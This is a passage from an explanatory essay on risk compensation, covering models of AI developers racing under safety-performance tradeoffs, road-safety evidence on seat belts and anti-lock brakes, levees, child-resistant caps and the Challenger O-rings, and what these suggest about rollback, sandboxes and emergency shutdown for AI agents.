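A developer with rivals has another reason to take risks, because a more capable system may win the market. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this competition. It uses a curve that gives the highest performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can expect a better product if it avoids a disaster.

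A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so each company's system is safer at the same performance as before. But each company can then move along the new curve towards higher performance and more risk, and it has to worry that its rivals will. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains that this move towards more risk can use up the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

The outcome depends on whether the companies have reached what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary can't turn added safety into performance, so they become safer. Companies far below it may become no safer until the cost of safety falls far enough for them to reach it. This is much the same U-shape as in the one-developer model. The group therefore reaches the awkward conclusion that safety research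 may be most useful when companies care little about safety. But safety research may also help companies develop new technology, which would push the boundary outwards and allow some compensation even by companies at the boundary.

A breakthrough can even raise total risk in this model, but only if it works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. In Trammell's model, however, such a backfire is the normal result when a developer is holding back. Neither model is based on data about real companies, so their results depend heavily on their formulas.

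*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that compensation can weaken or reverse safety gains, but this result also depends on restraint. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind in the race is not very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the state is close to the leader, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. The laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support, since participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. That experiment concerns the pressure to take risks, and doesn't show how people respond to being given a safeguard.

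According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the pressure is usually greater when a small lead is likely to decide the race. But a fierce race may also push every competitor to the performance boundary. A new safeguard would then keep most of its value, even though the world would be very dangerous.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of three AI labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. In the main scenario, the labs each use 50%, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, and the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

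Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept their original speed, this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Compensation in this model is fairly modest. Across the larger improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

One likely reason is that the labs are already close to their maximum speed. Even if they raised their research share from 50% to the 95% maximum, they would finish only about three and a half months sooner. When a common rule holds the labs back, they have much more room to respond. The best common research share for the labs rises from 0.06% to 0.22%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 5.8% to 4.9%.

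All such estimates depend on how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured this.

Safety progress can also encourage restraint, the reverse of risk compensation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that risk disaster whenever their capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research advances. Faster safety progress makes the firms more likely to wait for the threshold to catch up, presumably because the wait is shorter. But they may still end up racing even if safety advances almost as fast as they can advance their capabilities.

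### Developers that can afford more safety

The models above treat safety as something that comes from outside and leads developers to take risks. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from how much of a system's usefulness a developer is willing to give up to make it safer. People who want more safety can find techniques that add more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or they can persuade the developer to accept a larger loss, which the post calls increasing the safety budget.

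Suppose a developer accepts a 20% slowdown for safety, and someone finds a way to get the same protection with a 10% slowdown. If the developer still accepts 20%, it can use the other 10% for further protection, and there is no risk compensation even though safety is still slowing it down. If it speeds up instead, it is faster but no safer than before.

Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of developer. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the values and beliefs of people worried about safety but has to hurry, for example because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. Other developers care less about the risks and make concessions under pressure from their staff or others.

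In the post, Redwood Research argues that progress in capabilities can increase the rushed developer's safety budget. If each additional bit of speed is worth less than the last, a developer that becomes more powerful will use more of its advantage for safety. Redwood Research acknowledges, however, that the developer's lead may not last, because advances spread to other companies through products, hiring, conversations and hacking.

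*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) suggests when this weakness matters. In its model, competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is proportional to X^β and the odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to Y^α × p^(−θ), where X and Y are the computing power spent on performance and on safety, p is performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If identical competitors can all buy computing power more cheaply, a disaster becomes more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when it is smaller.

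For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a competitor quadruples its spending on both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. Its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by half if θ is 2, but rise by about 40% if θ is 0.5.

By contrast, a large enough subsidy to one competitor can put it so far ahead that it can win the race and still maintain a very high level of safety. A small subsidy may backfire, even if it goes to a developer that is somewhat more cautious than its rivals. So Redwood Research's argument is most convincing for a developer with a large and lasting lead, and least convincing when all developers advance together.

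The idea of a safety budget also fails when a developer is under pressure to satisfy regulators or poorly informed staff. The company will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, and Redwood Research warns that this may do little for actual safety. A shutdown button could appeal to such a company because it is easy to demonstrate. If the company then treats the button as permission for a wider release, the button adds more to its freedom to deploy than to its protection.

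### Who bears the harm

In Trammell's model, the developer dies in the catastrophe along with everyone else, so it has a strong reason to take the risk seriously. It accepts more risk only because it also expects to gain from C. People who gain less from C will judge the same choice differently.

Added safety can leave someone worse off if they value life without the risky system at 1, as the developer does, but receive only a tenth of the developer's gains. With C capped at 3, this person's expected value falls from 1 at S = 1 to 0.67 at S = 2 and 0.61 at S = 4, while the developer's rises from 1 to 1.89. The person remains worse off than at S = 1 until S passes about 11. This is the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe. They add that it can arise before any release, when a company decides whether to begin or continue training a model that is dangerous in itself.

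With several developers, each one also endangers the others. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a disaster harms every competitor, whoever causes it. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys everything the labs would have earned, but each lab considers only its own earnings when it speeds up. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points for labs that decide together. Ignoring the other labs' losses accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and competition for the commercial prize accounts for 7.5. The 7.5 figure is partly a result of Gan's choice to set the strength of that competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. Neither calculation includes losses to people outside the labs, so even the pace the labs would choose together could be too fast for everyone else.

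Choi's firm likewise considers only its own losses from a breach. In the example above, better access controls increased those losses from 6 to 8. If customers' losses grow in proportion, they also rise by a third, but the firm has no reason to consider them unless the law or its contracts make it pay.

Competition may help protect the people an AI model puts at risk if they can push its developer to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that bear the costs when the AI they use is unsafe, so they will pay its provider more for a safer one. Competition among these businesses then generally leads to more investment in safety. But the paper assumes that the businesses are alike, and its result holds because the people who would be harmed are the provider's customers. Someone whose records leak from a company they have never dealt with doesn't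 have that influence over the provider.

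## What road safety studies found about driver behaviour

Drivers face much the same choice as the developers in these models. In Peltzman's 1975 model, drivers want what he called driving intensity, such as more speed or thrills, but more intensity raises their chance of dying. A safer car makes extra intensity less dangerous, so they drive more intensely, but the model doesn't predict how much more. In *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a 2006 review of the research up to that time, Vrolix points out that drivers can offset some of the added safety and still be safer than before. Measuring how much they offset requires data on real drivers.

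The economist David Henderson writes on Econlib that he was driving at 65 to 70 miles per hour when his daughter, who was about seven, asked to undo her seat belt to reach a book in the back of the car. He and his wife let her, but he slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely. Her belt clearly affected how he drove, but her question had just made him think about it, whereas most drivers fasten their belts out of habit.

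### Peltzman's study and its critics

Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how, before the new vehicle standards, the death rate had varied with income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a general trend over time. He then projected what the death rate would have been without the standards and compared this with the actual rate.

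The actual death rate was no lower than the projection. Deaths among people in cars had fallen, but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen, as had accidents that damaged only property. A padded instrument panel can't protect a pedestrian, so the increase in pedestrian deaths suggests that people were driving less carefully.

Peltzman was more confident that car safety regulation had no effect on the death rate than that riskier driving was the reason. He calls the lack of effect the finding he can put forward "most confidently", in a line quoted at the start of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter of a book on the UCLA school of economics. On driver behaviour, Peltzman (1975) says only, in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

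The result depends heavily on the projected number of deaths without the standards. Suppose the model projects 100, but 110 people would have died. If 100 people die with the standards in place, the standards will seem to have had no effect, although they saved ten lives.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that Peltzman used trends in published death figures, whereas other researchers had found that seat belts and new car designs substantially reduced occupant deaths in crashes. Those findings alone don't refute Peltzman, because he agreed that occupants were safer. The disagreement was about whether drivers had become more dangerous to everyone else.

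*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) analysed data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. After allowing for each vehicle's type and age, it found that federal safety standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. It estimated the total reduction at about 37,000 deaths. If the standards had made drivers much more reckless, fatal collisions with pedestrians should have increased. But the standards also required dual brakes, which protect pedestrians too, and this benefit might have hidden a modest increase in recklessness.

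Crandall and Graham's 1984 result fell between these two. According to Vrolix, they extended Peltzman's data to 1981 and added factors he had left out, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but it was far too small to offset the lives saved in cars.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test of risk compensation than Peltzman's, because governments introduced them at different times and seat belts don't protect pedestrians. Wearing a seat belt reduces a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40 to 50%.

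Britain's seat belt law took effect at the end of January 1983. In an early study of its effects, Harvey and Durbin analysed monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984. They found that casualties fell by 23% among car drivers, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause, since something other than the law might have changed at the same time.

Another difficulty is that danger can make people wear belts. If people in states with dangerous roads wear belts more, belts can appear to increase deaths even while preventing them. Cohen and Einav showed how much this matters in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), using data on belt use and deaths in all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. When they compared states with one another, higher belt use went with more deaths among pedestrians,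 cyclists and motorcyclists, which looks like risk compensation. But the same comparison also suggested that belts increased deaths among people in cars, which is hard to believe.

Cohen and Einav then compared each state with itself over time. They also used the belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that were unlikely to be a response to local danger. They found that a 1% increase in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars.

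This doesn't prove that the effect on people outside cars was zero. In one version of the calculation, Cohen and Einav's best estimate works out at 13 extra deaths outside cars for every 100 that belts prevented inside them, with a plausible range from roughly 13 fewer to 40 more. In another version, the best estimate is slightly below zero. They also couldn't explain why, when states let the police stop drivers merely for not wearing a belt, deaths outside cars rose by about 9% in one version of the calculation, though not in another. Their data are therefore strong evidence against full compensation but are consistent with a moderate amount.

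Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. They found that laws allowing such police stops reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Most of their estimates for people outside cars show no effect, though a few show an increase. Both papers measure deaths per mile, so they would miss any harm from people driving more, a response the next section considers.

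Experiments suggest that some people drive less cautiously when they start wearing a seat belt. Streff and Geller found that go-kart drivers who first drove without a belt went faster once they put one on. Janssen found that Dutch motorists who didn't normally wear belts drove faster when they had to wear one on a 105 km motorway route. In a follow-up study, new wearers also tended to follow other cars more closely.

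*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites a test-track study in which putting on a seat belt or taking it off made no consistent difference to speed. Its own estimate for belt laws, in the terms used here, is an offset between −20% and 10%. The negative end of that range means that drivers might become slightly more careful, perhaps because fastening the belt reminds them that they could crash.

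### Wilde's target level of risk

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts that none of these laws will work for long unless they change people's target level of risk. In his account, drivers who feel less risk than their target speed up or pay less attention. Everyone's adjustments together produce the accident rate, which after a delay feeds back into how much risk people feel. A government can change the target, for example by rewarding drivers who avoid crashes.

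Supporters often point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their old levels over about a year. Drivers apparently felt endangered and took great care until they got used to the change. This is good evidence that perceived risk affects driving. But the switch didn't make roads permanently safer or more dangerous, so most theories would predict a return to the old accident rate once drivers had adjusted.

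Evidence on small cars gives Wilde's view more support. According to *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a driver in a crash between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to suffer serious injury or death as a driver in a crash between two large ones. Yet relative to the number of cars registered, and allowing for drivers' ages, crashes between small cars caused 30% fewer injuries and deaths. Drivers of small cars may have more than offset the greater danger by driving more carefully. They may also have driven fewer miles, which these figures don't adjust for.

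The effects of seat belt laws are much harder to reconcile with risk homeostasis, under which the benefit should fade. Anderson and colleagues found that occupant deaths fell by about 5% in the year a strict law took effect and by nearly 9% after four years or more. Evans and Graham studied American belt laws from 1975 to 1987 and rejected homeostasis because occupant deaths fell by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. They still found some evidence of partial compensation, since pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose in states with weaker enforcement.

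Wilde's theory is very difficult to test because he doesn't explain how to measure the amount of risk people are willing to accept. A defender could reply that the laws also reduced that amount, and could say the same about any other safety measure that works.

The offset also varies greatly between measures, whereas under risk homeostasis it would be near 100% for all of them in the long run. In one experiment, Evans and Herman varied a car's acceleration and asked drivers to judge the last safe moment to cross in front of an oncoming car. The faster setting gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps, an offset of 74%. The offset for seat belts seems to be close to zero.

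Painted crossings may have made pedestrians less safe. Over five years, cars hit 177 people in 400 marked crossings and 31 in 400 unmarked ones. After adjusting for the greater number of people using the marked crossings, their users were still about twice as likely to be hit. Paint doesn't physically stop a car, so this may be more a case of false security than of people responding to a real improvement.

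The statistician Smeed had anticipated the main objection to homeostasis in 1949. He thought there would nearly always be "a tendency of this sort", but saw no reason why it should always produce exactly the same number of accidents as before.

### Anti-lock brakes in Munich and elsewhere

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They performed well on test tracks, and a study of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every German car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes.

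In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested homeostasis by randomly assigning taxi drivers in Munich to otherwise identical cars with or without these brakes. Random assignment mattered because reckless drivers might otherwise have been more likely to choose the better brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986.

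Vrolix reports that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, cornered more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and braked very hard more often. They were also involved in more situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways the drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating the brakes in some conditions. A further year of records showed no difference in the overall accident rate, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should help most.

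The offset in Munich was about 100% if we only count accidents, but *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* says that the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm. However, the further year of records showed no difference in severity. One company's taxis may also have had too few accidents to reveal a 10 to 15% improvement.

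In Oslo, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. But when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lent six cars fitted with measuring instruments to drivers for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one month without, it found no significant difference in speed, following distance or lane changes. In a separate study of speeds on real roads, NHTSA again found no sign that drivers were adapting to the brakes.

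Experience may explain the difference between taxi drivers and ordinary motorists. In a Canadian study of 81 people, those who had been shown how much control the brakes gave them drove faster around a curve than those who hadn't. Taxi drivers brake all day and earn more if they arrive sooner, whereas an ordinary motorist may go for months without braking hard enough to notice how much control the brakes give.

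Crash records show that a safeguard can also become less useful even when drivers stay just as careful. In five American states, anti-lock brakes made a car 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Drivers need not have changed their behaviour to cause this increase, because a car that stops more quickly gives the driver behind less time to react. On dry roads, however, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving vehicle ahead, which suggests that their drivers were going faster or following too closely.

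### Racing drivers

NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. According to a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, which Econlib quotes, the rule almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race increased.

The offset in injuries was evidently small, because each crash had become so much less dangerous that even a large increase in crashes couldn't bring injuries back to their old level. But the rule did lead to more wrecked cars. Whether a safeguard seems to have backfired can therefore depend on which kind of harm people count.

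### When people compensate

In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund set out four conditions for people to "use up" the safety that a measure gives them: they notice the measure, feel some effect from it, have a reason to change their behaviour and are free to change it.

Few drivers know that their car doors contain steel beams, so the beams are unlikely to change how they drive. Drivers feel better brakes whenever they stop hard, while an airbag does nothing until a crash.

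Taxi drivers have a reason to drive faster when it lets them fit in another fare, and drivers can usually do so because the police don't enforce most traffic laws rigorously.

These conditions explain much of the evidence. Seat belts and anti-lock brakes are both easy to notice, but habitual belt wearers get little sense of added control from the belt. Other researchers have also found that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that reduce injuries. One likely reason is that drivers can feel the accident-prevention measures working.

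The NASCAR restraint is an exception. It only reduces injuries, but racing drivers have a great deal to gain from taking risks and know their equipment well. The evidence on airbags is mixed. Peterson and colleagues found that models newly fitted with airbags had relatively more injury claims in some years but not in others.

### Supervising a partly automated car

Partial automation takes over some of the driving, but the driver must still watch the road. One early form, adaptive cruise control, holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep a set gap behind the vehicle ahead. Vrolix reviews experiments on it from 1995 to 2004.

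Some drivers used adaptive cruise control to take more risk. In a trial on a major highway, Ward and colleagues found that people set higher speeds than they drove manually and tended to leave shorter gaps. These were deliberate choices, so they look like risk compensation.

Other drivers took no obvious extra risk but were less ready to act. Stanton and colleagues found no difference in speed or following distance, but four of their twelve drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. In a simulator study by Nilsson, drivers approached a queue of stationary traffic, which was an uncovered hazard because the system wasn't designed to detect it. Drivers using the system reacted too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it. They knew about the system's limits but seem to have relied on it anyway.

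Late reactions are hard to interpret. In a test-track study of 18 drivers by Rudin-Brown and Parker, people using a system that slows the car automatically responded to brake lights ahead by braking within a safe time about a third less often than without it. The effect was strongest among people who enjoy thrills. Some of them may have chosen to pay less attention because they expected the car to slow down, which would be compensation. Others may have found it hard to concentrate with less to do.

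Researchers could distinguish risk compensation from complacency by tracking when drivers' attention falls. Drivers are probably compensating if their attention drops as soon as they learn that the car will brake for them, while complacency is more likely if it declines over many uneventful hours.

These experiments used early systems, and many newer ones also steer. Drivers with less to do may find it harder to stay alert, so the size of these effects could be quite different now.

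### Rollback, sandboxes and emergency shutdown

Hedlund's conditions suggest some predictions about AI safeguards. These are inferences, because his conditions come from injury research and the studies above covered drivers rather than people supervising AI agents.

Rollback should produce strong risk compensation among programmers who use it often. They may restore files several times a day, so they learn how well it works, as drivers do with good brakes. They also have an obvious reason to set larger tasks. Rollback does resemble a seat belt in limiting the damage from a mistake without preventing the mistake, which might suggest a weak response, but most drivers seldom find out how well a belt works.

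How people respond to a sandbox probably depends on who controls it. A programmer who turns one on knows it is there and may let the agent work unattended. If a provider runs every agent in a sandbox without telling users, they have nothing to react to, as with the beams in car doors. A user who becomes careless still can't expose anything outside the sandbox unless they can loosen its limits.

Most users will never see an emergency shutdown, so it probably won't change their behaviour much. But the managers who decide on a release do know about the shutdown, and they may be competing with other companies. The NASCAR result suggests that people in that position may take more risks even when they hope never to need the protection.

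Employers can also control programmers more closely than the police can control drivers. A company can record every change to an agent's permissions and require approval for some, which could make risk compensation weaker than it is on the road.

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that dangerous drivers usually risk their own lives, which limits how much extra risk most of them will accept. A developer whose agent leaks a customer list may lose some business or nothing at all. Pedestrian deaths are a closer parallel, but even a driver who hits a pedestrian will usually know about it and may face prosecution. The small offsets for seat belts are therefore weak evidence that developers will stay careful when a safeguard protects their own files but not their customers.

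## Evidence from levees, medicine caps, redundancy and software rollback

A seat belt mostly protects people who would have been in the car anyway, but a levee (an embankment that keeps a river off low-lying land) may also lead people to build new houses on the land it protects. Similarly, a company that trusts rollback may let an agent work on files it would otherwise have kept out of reach.

### Building behind levees

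In the 1940s the geographer Gilbert White argued that people largely cause their own flood losses, even though floods are natural. He thought levees and dams encouraged people to settle on floodplains. A levee stops the frequent small floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people build there, but eventually a flood comes over the top.

Suppose a riverside town has a moderate flood every ten years that does $10 million of damage, and a great flood every 200 years that does $60 million. Its expected damage is $1.3 million a year. A levee that stops only the moderate floods cuts this to $0.3 million, so the town would have to grow by a break-even factor of about 4.3 to cancel the benefit. If the town doubles in size, expected damage rises to $0.6 million a year, less than half of what it was before the levee. But the great flood will now do $120 million of damage instead of $60 million.

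The average and the worst case can therefore move in opposite directions. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) is mainly about the worst case. Burby argues that the US government substantially increased the potential for catastrophic damage by trying to make hazardous areas safer. He calls this the "safe development paradox" and uses it to explain the enormous losses in New Orleans in 2005. We can't tell from those losses alone whether the city's levees increased flood damage overall, because we would also need to estimate how much damage they had prevented in smaller floods.

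Burby also describes a "local government paradox" in which local officials do too little to limit the danger from disasters, even though their own residents suffer most. One likely reason is that new houses bring in tax revenue at once, while a flood may come long after the officials have left office.

It is hard to measure how much construction a levee causes, because governments tend to put levees where they already expect growth. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compare changes over time in places that got a new levee with changes in places that didn't. Suppose construction rose from 40 new houses a year to 90 in the places with new levees, and from 40 to 60 in the others. It grew by a factor of 2.25 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, so the levees apparently raised the rate of construction by half (2.25/1.5 = 1.5). The method also accounts for lasting differences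 between places, such as being close to a large city.

One study found that new levees raised the rate of residential building by more than 50%. A separate analysis found that the effect had weakened but persisted decades later.

The method doesn't fully solve the problem. If officials built a levee because they knew a boom was about to start there, the method would wrongly attribute the boom to the levee. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect if some builders moved their projects from unprotected to protected land. Such a move makes a house safer if the builder would otherwise have chosen an unprotected floodplain, but less safe if the alternative was a hill.

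Building 50% faster also puts much less than 50% more property at risk. Suppose the town has 1,000 houses and would have added 20 a year, but adds 30 a year because of the levee. After 20 years it has 1,600 houses instead of 1,400, which is 14% more. With a break-even factor of 4.3, this gives an offset of about 4%. Even if the faster building went on forever, the town would have at most 1.5 times as many houses as it would have without the levee, and the offset would stay below 15%. The true figure could be higher if the new houses are more expensive or stand on lower ground.

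The result is very different for empty land. Floods do little damage where there are no houses, so a levee that leads to a new suburb there can only increase flood damage. This may describe Natomas, a neighbourhood of Sacramento in California. The geologist Nicholas Pinter says in CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage* (2016) that the purpose of the Natomas levee was to encourage construction. Similarly, a company that builds a sandbox so that it can leave agents running all night is adding a safeguard in order to increase exposure. An estimate of the sandbox's offset that starts from the old pattern of use will miss most of the new risk.

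Pinter also led a study of levees along the Mississippi, which found that people living behind them may face a greater risk of flood damage than they would without the levees. But this finding doesn't isolate risk compensation, because levees would shift flood risk even if nobody built another house. According to Pinter, each inch added to a levee moves flood risk to the opposite bank, to places upstream and downstream, and even to some residents of the same levee system.

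### Child-resistant medicine caps

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The caps should reduce poisonings unless children come across the bottles more often than before. *The Lulling Effect* (Viscusi, 1984) found that the rule had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, while poisonings from other painkillers rose.

Between 1971 and 1980, painkiller poisonings among children under five rose by more than a third, from 1.1 to 1.5 cases per 1,000. Higher painkiller sales explained part of the rise, but 47% of it came from an upward shift, starting in 1972, that sales did not explain. Viscusi estimated that the rule led to 3,500 additional poisonings a year. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post that reprints this conclusion, misreports the poisonings as deaths. That can't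 be right, since accidental poisonings of every kind killed 450 children under five in 1962.

Viscusi's explanation is that the caps lulled parents into taking less care with medicines in general. Many precautions protect against several dangers. A parent who keeps every medicine in a locked cabinet may stop locking it once the aspirin has a safety cap, which leaves the bottles with ordinary caps within reach too. Viscusi found a similar pattern for prescription drugs and cleaning products, and thought fully rational parents were unlikely to react so strongly.

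If this is right, a safeguard can worsen the hazards it doesn't cover even when use does not increase. The break-even calculation would then be too optimistic, because in it the harm from those hazards grows only in proportion to use.

Other researchers viewed the caps much more favourably. Clarke and Walton (1979), in *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children*, compared poisonings before the rule with those two to three years after it. They estimated that the caps reduced cases by 45 to 55% for baby aspirin and by 40 to 45% for other aspirin.

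The two results can be reconciled if aspirin poisonings were already falling. A rate that falls by 20% a year will roughly halve in three years, even without a new cap. A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole fall to the caps, whereas Viscusi attributed only a change in the trend to them. His method can also mislead, because the old trend might have flattened out without the caps, in which case he would have missed a real benefit. Peltzman's projection of road deaths had the same weakness.

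Hilton (1992), in *Risk and Value Judgments*, describes a later study by staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency that took over the rules. The study estimated that child-resistant packaging for prescription drugs may have prevented 340 deaths among children under five between 1974 and 1986. Hilton points out that more young children were in day care by then and that parents may have become more aware of the danger, so the packaging may not explain the whole fall in deaths. Still, that fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the caps led to more poisonings, unless the additional poisonings were mostly mild.

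Some of the protection was lost because the caps were a nuisance, not because people felt safe. A package could pass the official test if it kept out at least 85% of young children for five minutes, even if as many as one adult in ten could not open it. Some adults chose ordinary bottles, left the caps loose or moved the pills to another container. Hilton reports a 1989 study in which 44% of the prescription drugs that children had swallowed did not come in child-resistant packaging. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Caregivers to blame for half of kids poisoned by prescription medications* (2020) describes the same problem in a 2017 study at five American poison centres, where more than half of the young children poisoned by prescription pills got them after an adult had taken them out of the packaging.

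A parent is compensating for risk if they leave the bottle on a low shelf because they trust the cap, but not if they leave the cap off because it is stiff. Poisoning statistics can't separate the two cases. They need different remedies, because a cap that is easier to open would help only in the second case. Programmers may likewise turn off a sandbox because it blocks their work, whether or not they feel safe.

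### Backup guards and the *Challenger* O-rings

Organisations, like individual parents and house buyers, can respond to protection by taking more risk. The political scientist Scott Sagan described how this might happen with redundancy, which means having a backup component or person in case the first fails.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards could reduce security for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which a single cause, such as a guard who helps the attackers, defeats several protections at once. The second is social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others to stay alert. The third is overcompensation, another name for risk compensation, in which an organisation takes more risks because it believes its backups will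 protect it.

Sagan's example of overcompensation is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets, and managers regarded the second ring as a backup. They launched on an unusually cold morning in January 1986, although engineers had warned them about the seals. The cold had stiffened both rings, so hot gas escaped through a joint, and all seven astronauts died.

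The accident combined overcompensation with a common-mode error. Suppose each ring has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both rings fail is 1 in 10,000 per launch. But if a tenth of each ring's failures have a cause that disables both, such as cold, the chance is about 1 in 900. Managers who assumed independence would be accepting eleven times as much risk as they thought. Rollback and backups can have the same problem, for instance if an agent has permission to delete both the working files and the stored copies.

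We can't know from one accident what the managers would have done if the joint had had only one ring. They were also under pressure to keep to a launch schedule, so they might have launched anyway.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three reasons by simulating a simple security system as guards were added. The simulation supported two of them. Common-mode errors could make additional guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation didn't make the system backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. No real guards were involved, so these results follow from the simulation's assumptions.

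Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, made a more basic objection in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He takes the side effects seriously and adds others, including that guards may stop feeling like valued members of a team. He cites interviews suggesting that problems of this kind had appeared at some American nuclear plants. But he points out, as Sagan also accepted, that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. This seems right, and it applies equally to AI safeguards.

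### Control over personal information

Experiments can answer the question that *Challenger* leaves open, because researchers can give some people more control than others and compare them. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) reports three experiments that did this with university students' control over personal information. The experiments are especially relevant to permission settings, which let a user decide what an AI system may see but not what happens to the information afterwards.

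In one experiment, 134 students took a survey with ten questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and drug use. The researchers said they intended to publish the answers in a bulletin. One group read that answering a question meant allowing publication, so these students could keep something private only by leaving the question blank. Other students had to tick a box to allow publication, either one box for all their answers or a separate box for each.

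The boxes gave students strictly more control, yet they led students to publish more. The share of answers that students both gave and released was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box, and 36 points higher with a box for each question, than in the group with no boxes. A further group could also choose whether to publish their gender, age and country of birth, details that would make them much easier to identify. All of them agreed to publish all three, and they were about as open on the sensitive questions as the other students with a single box.

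Another experiment reduced control and risk together. The researchers told 132 students that their answers to 40 questions would form profiles on a new campus website. About half of the students were told that their profile would definitely appear, and the rest were told that a random half of the profiles would appear. The second group faced half the chance of publication but answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

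This is the opposite of risk compensation. If the students in the second group had answered as freely as the first, about 40 of every 100 intrusive questions would have led to a published answer. About 31 did, compared with 81 in the first group, so the offset was about −24%. The students' feeling of control seems to have mattered more to them than the actual risk. An undo button makes its user feel strongly in control, while a provider's hidden monitoring may reduce risk just as much without giving the user any feeling of control.

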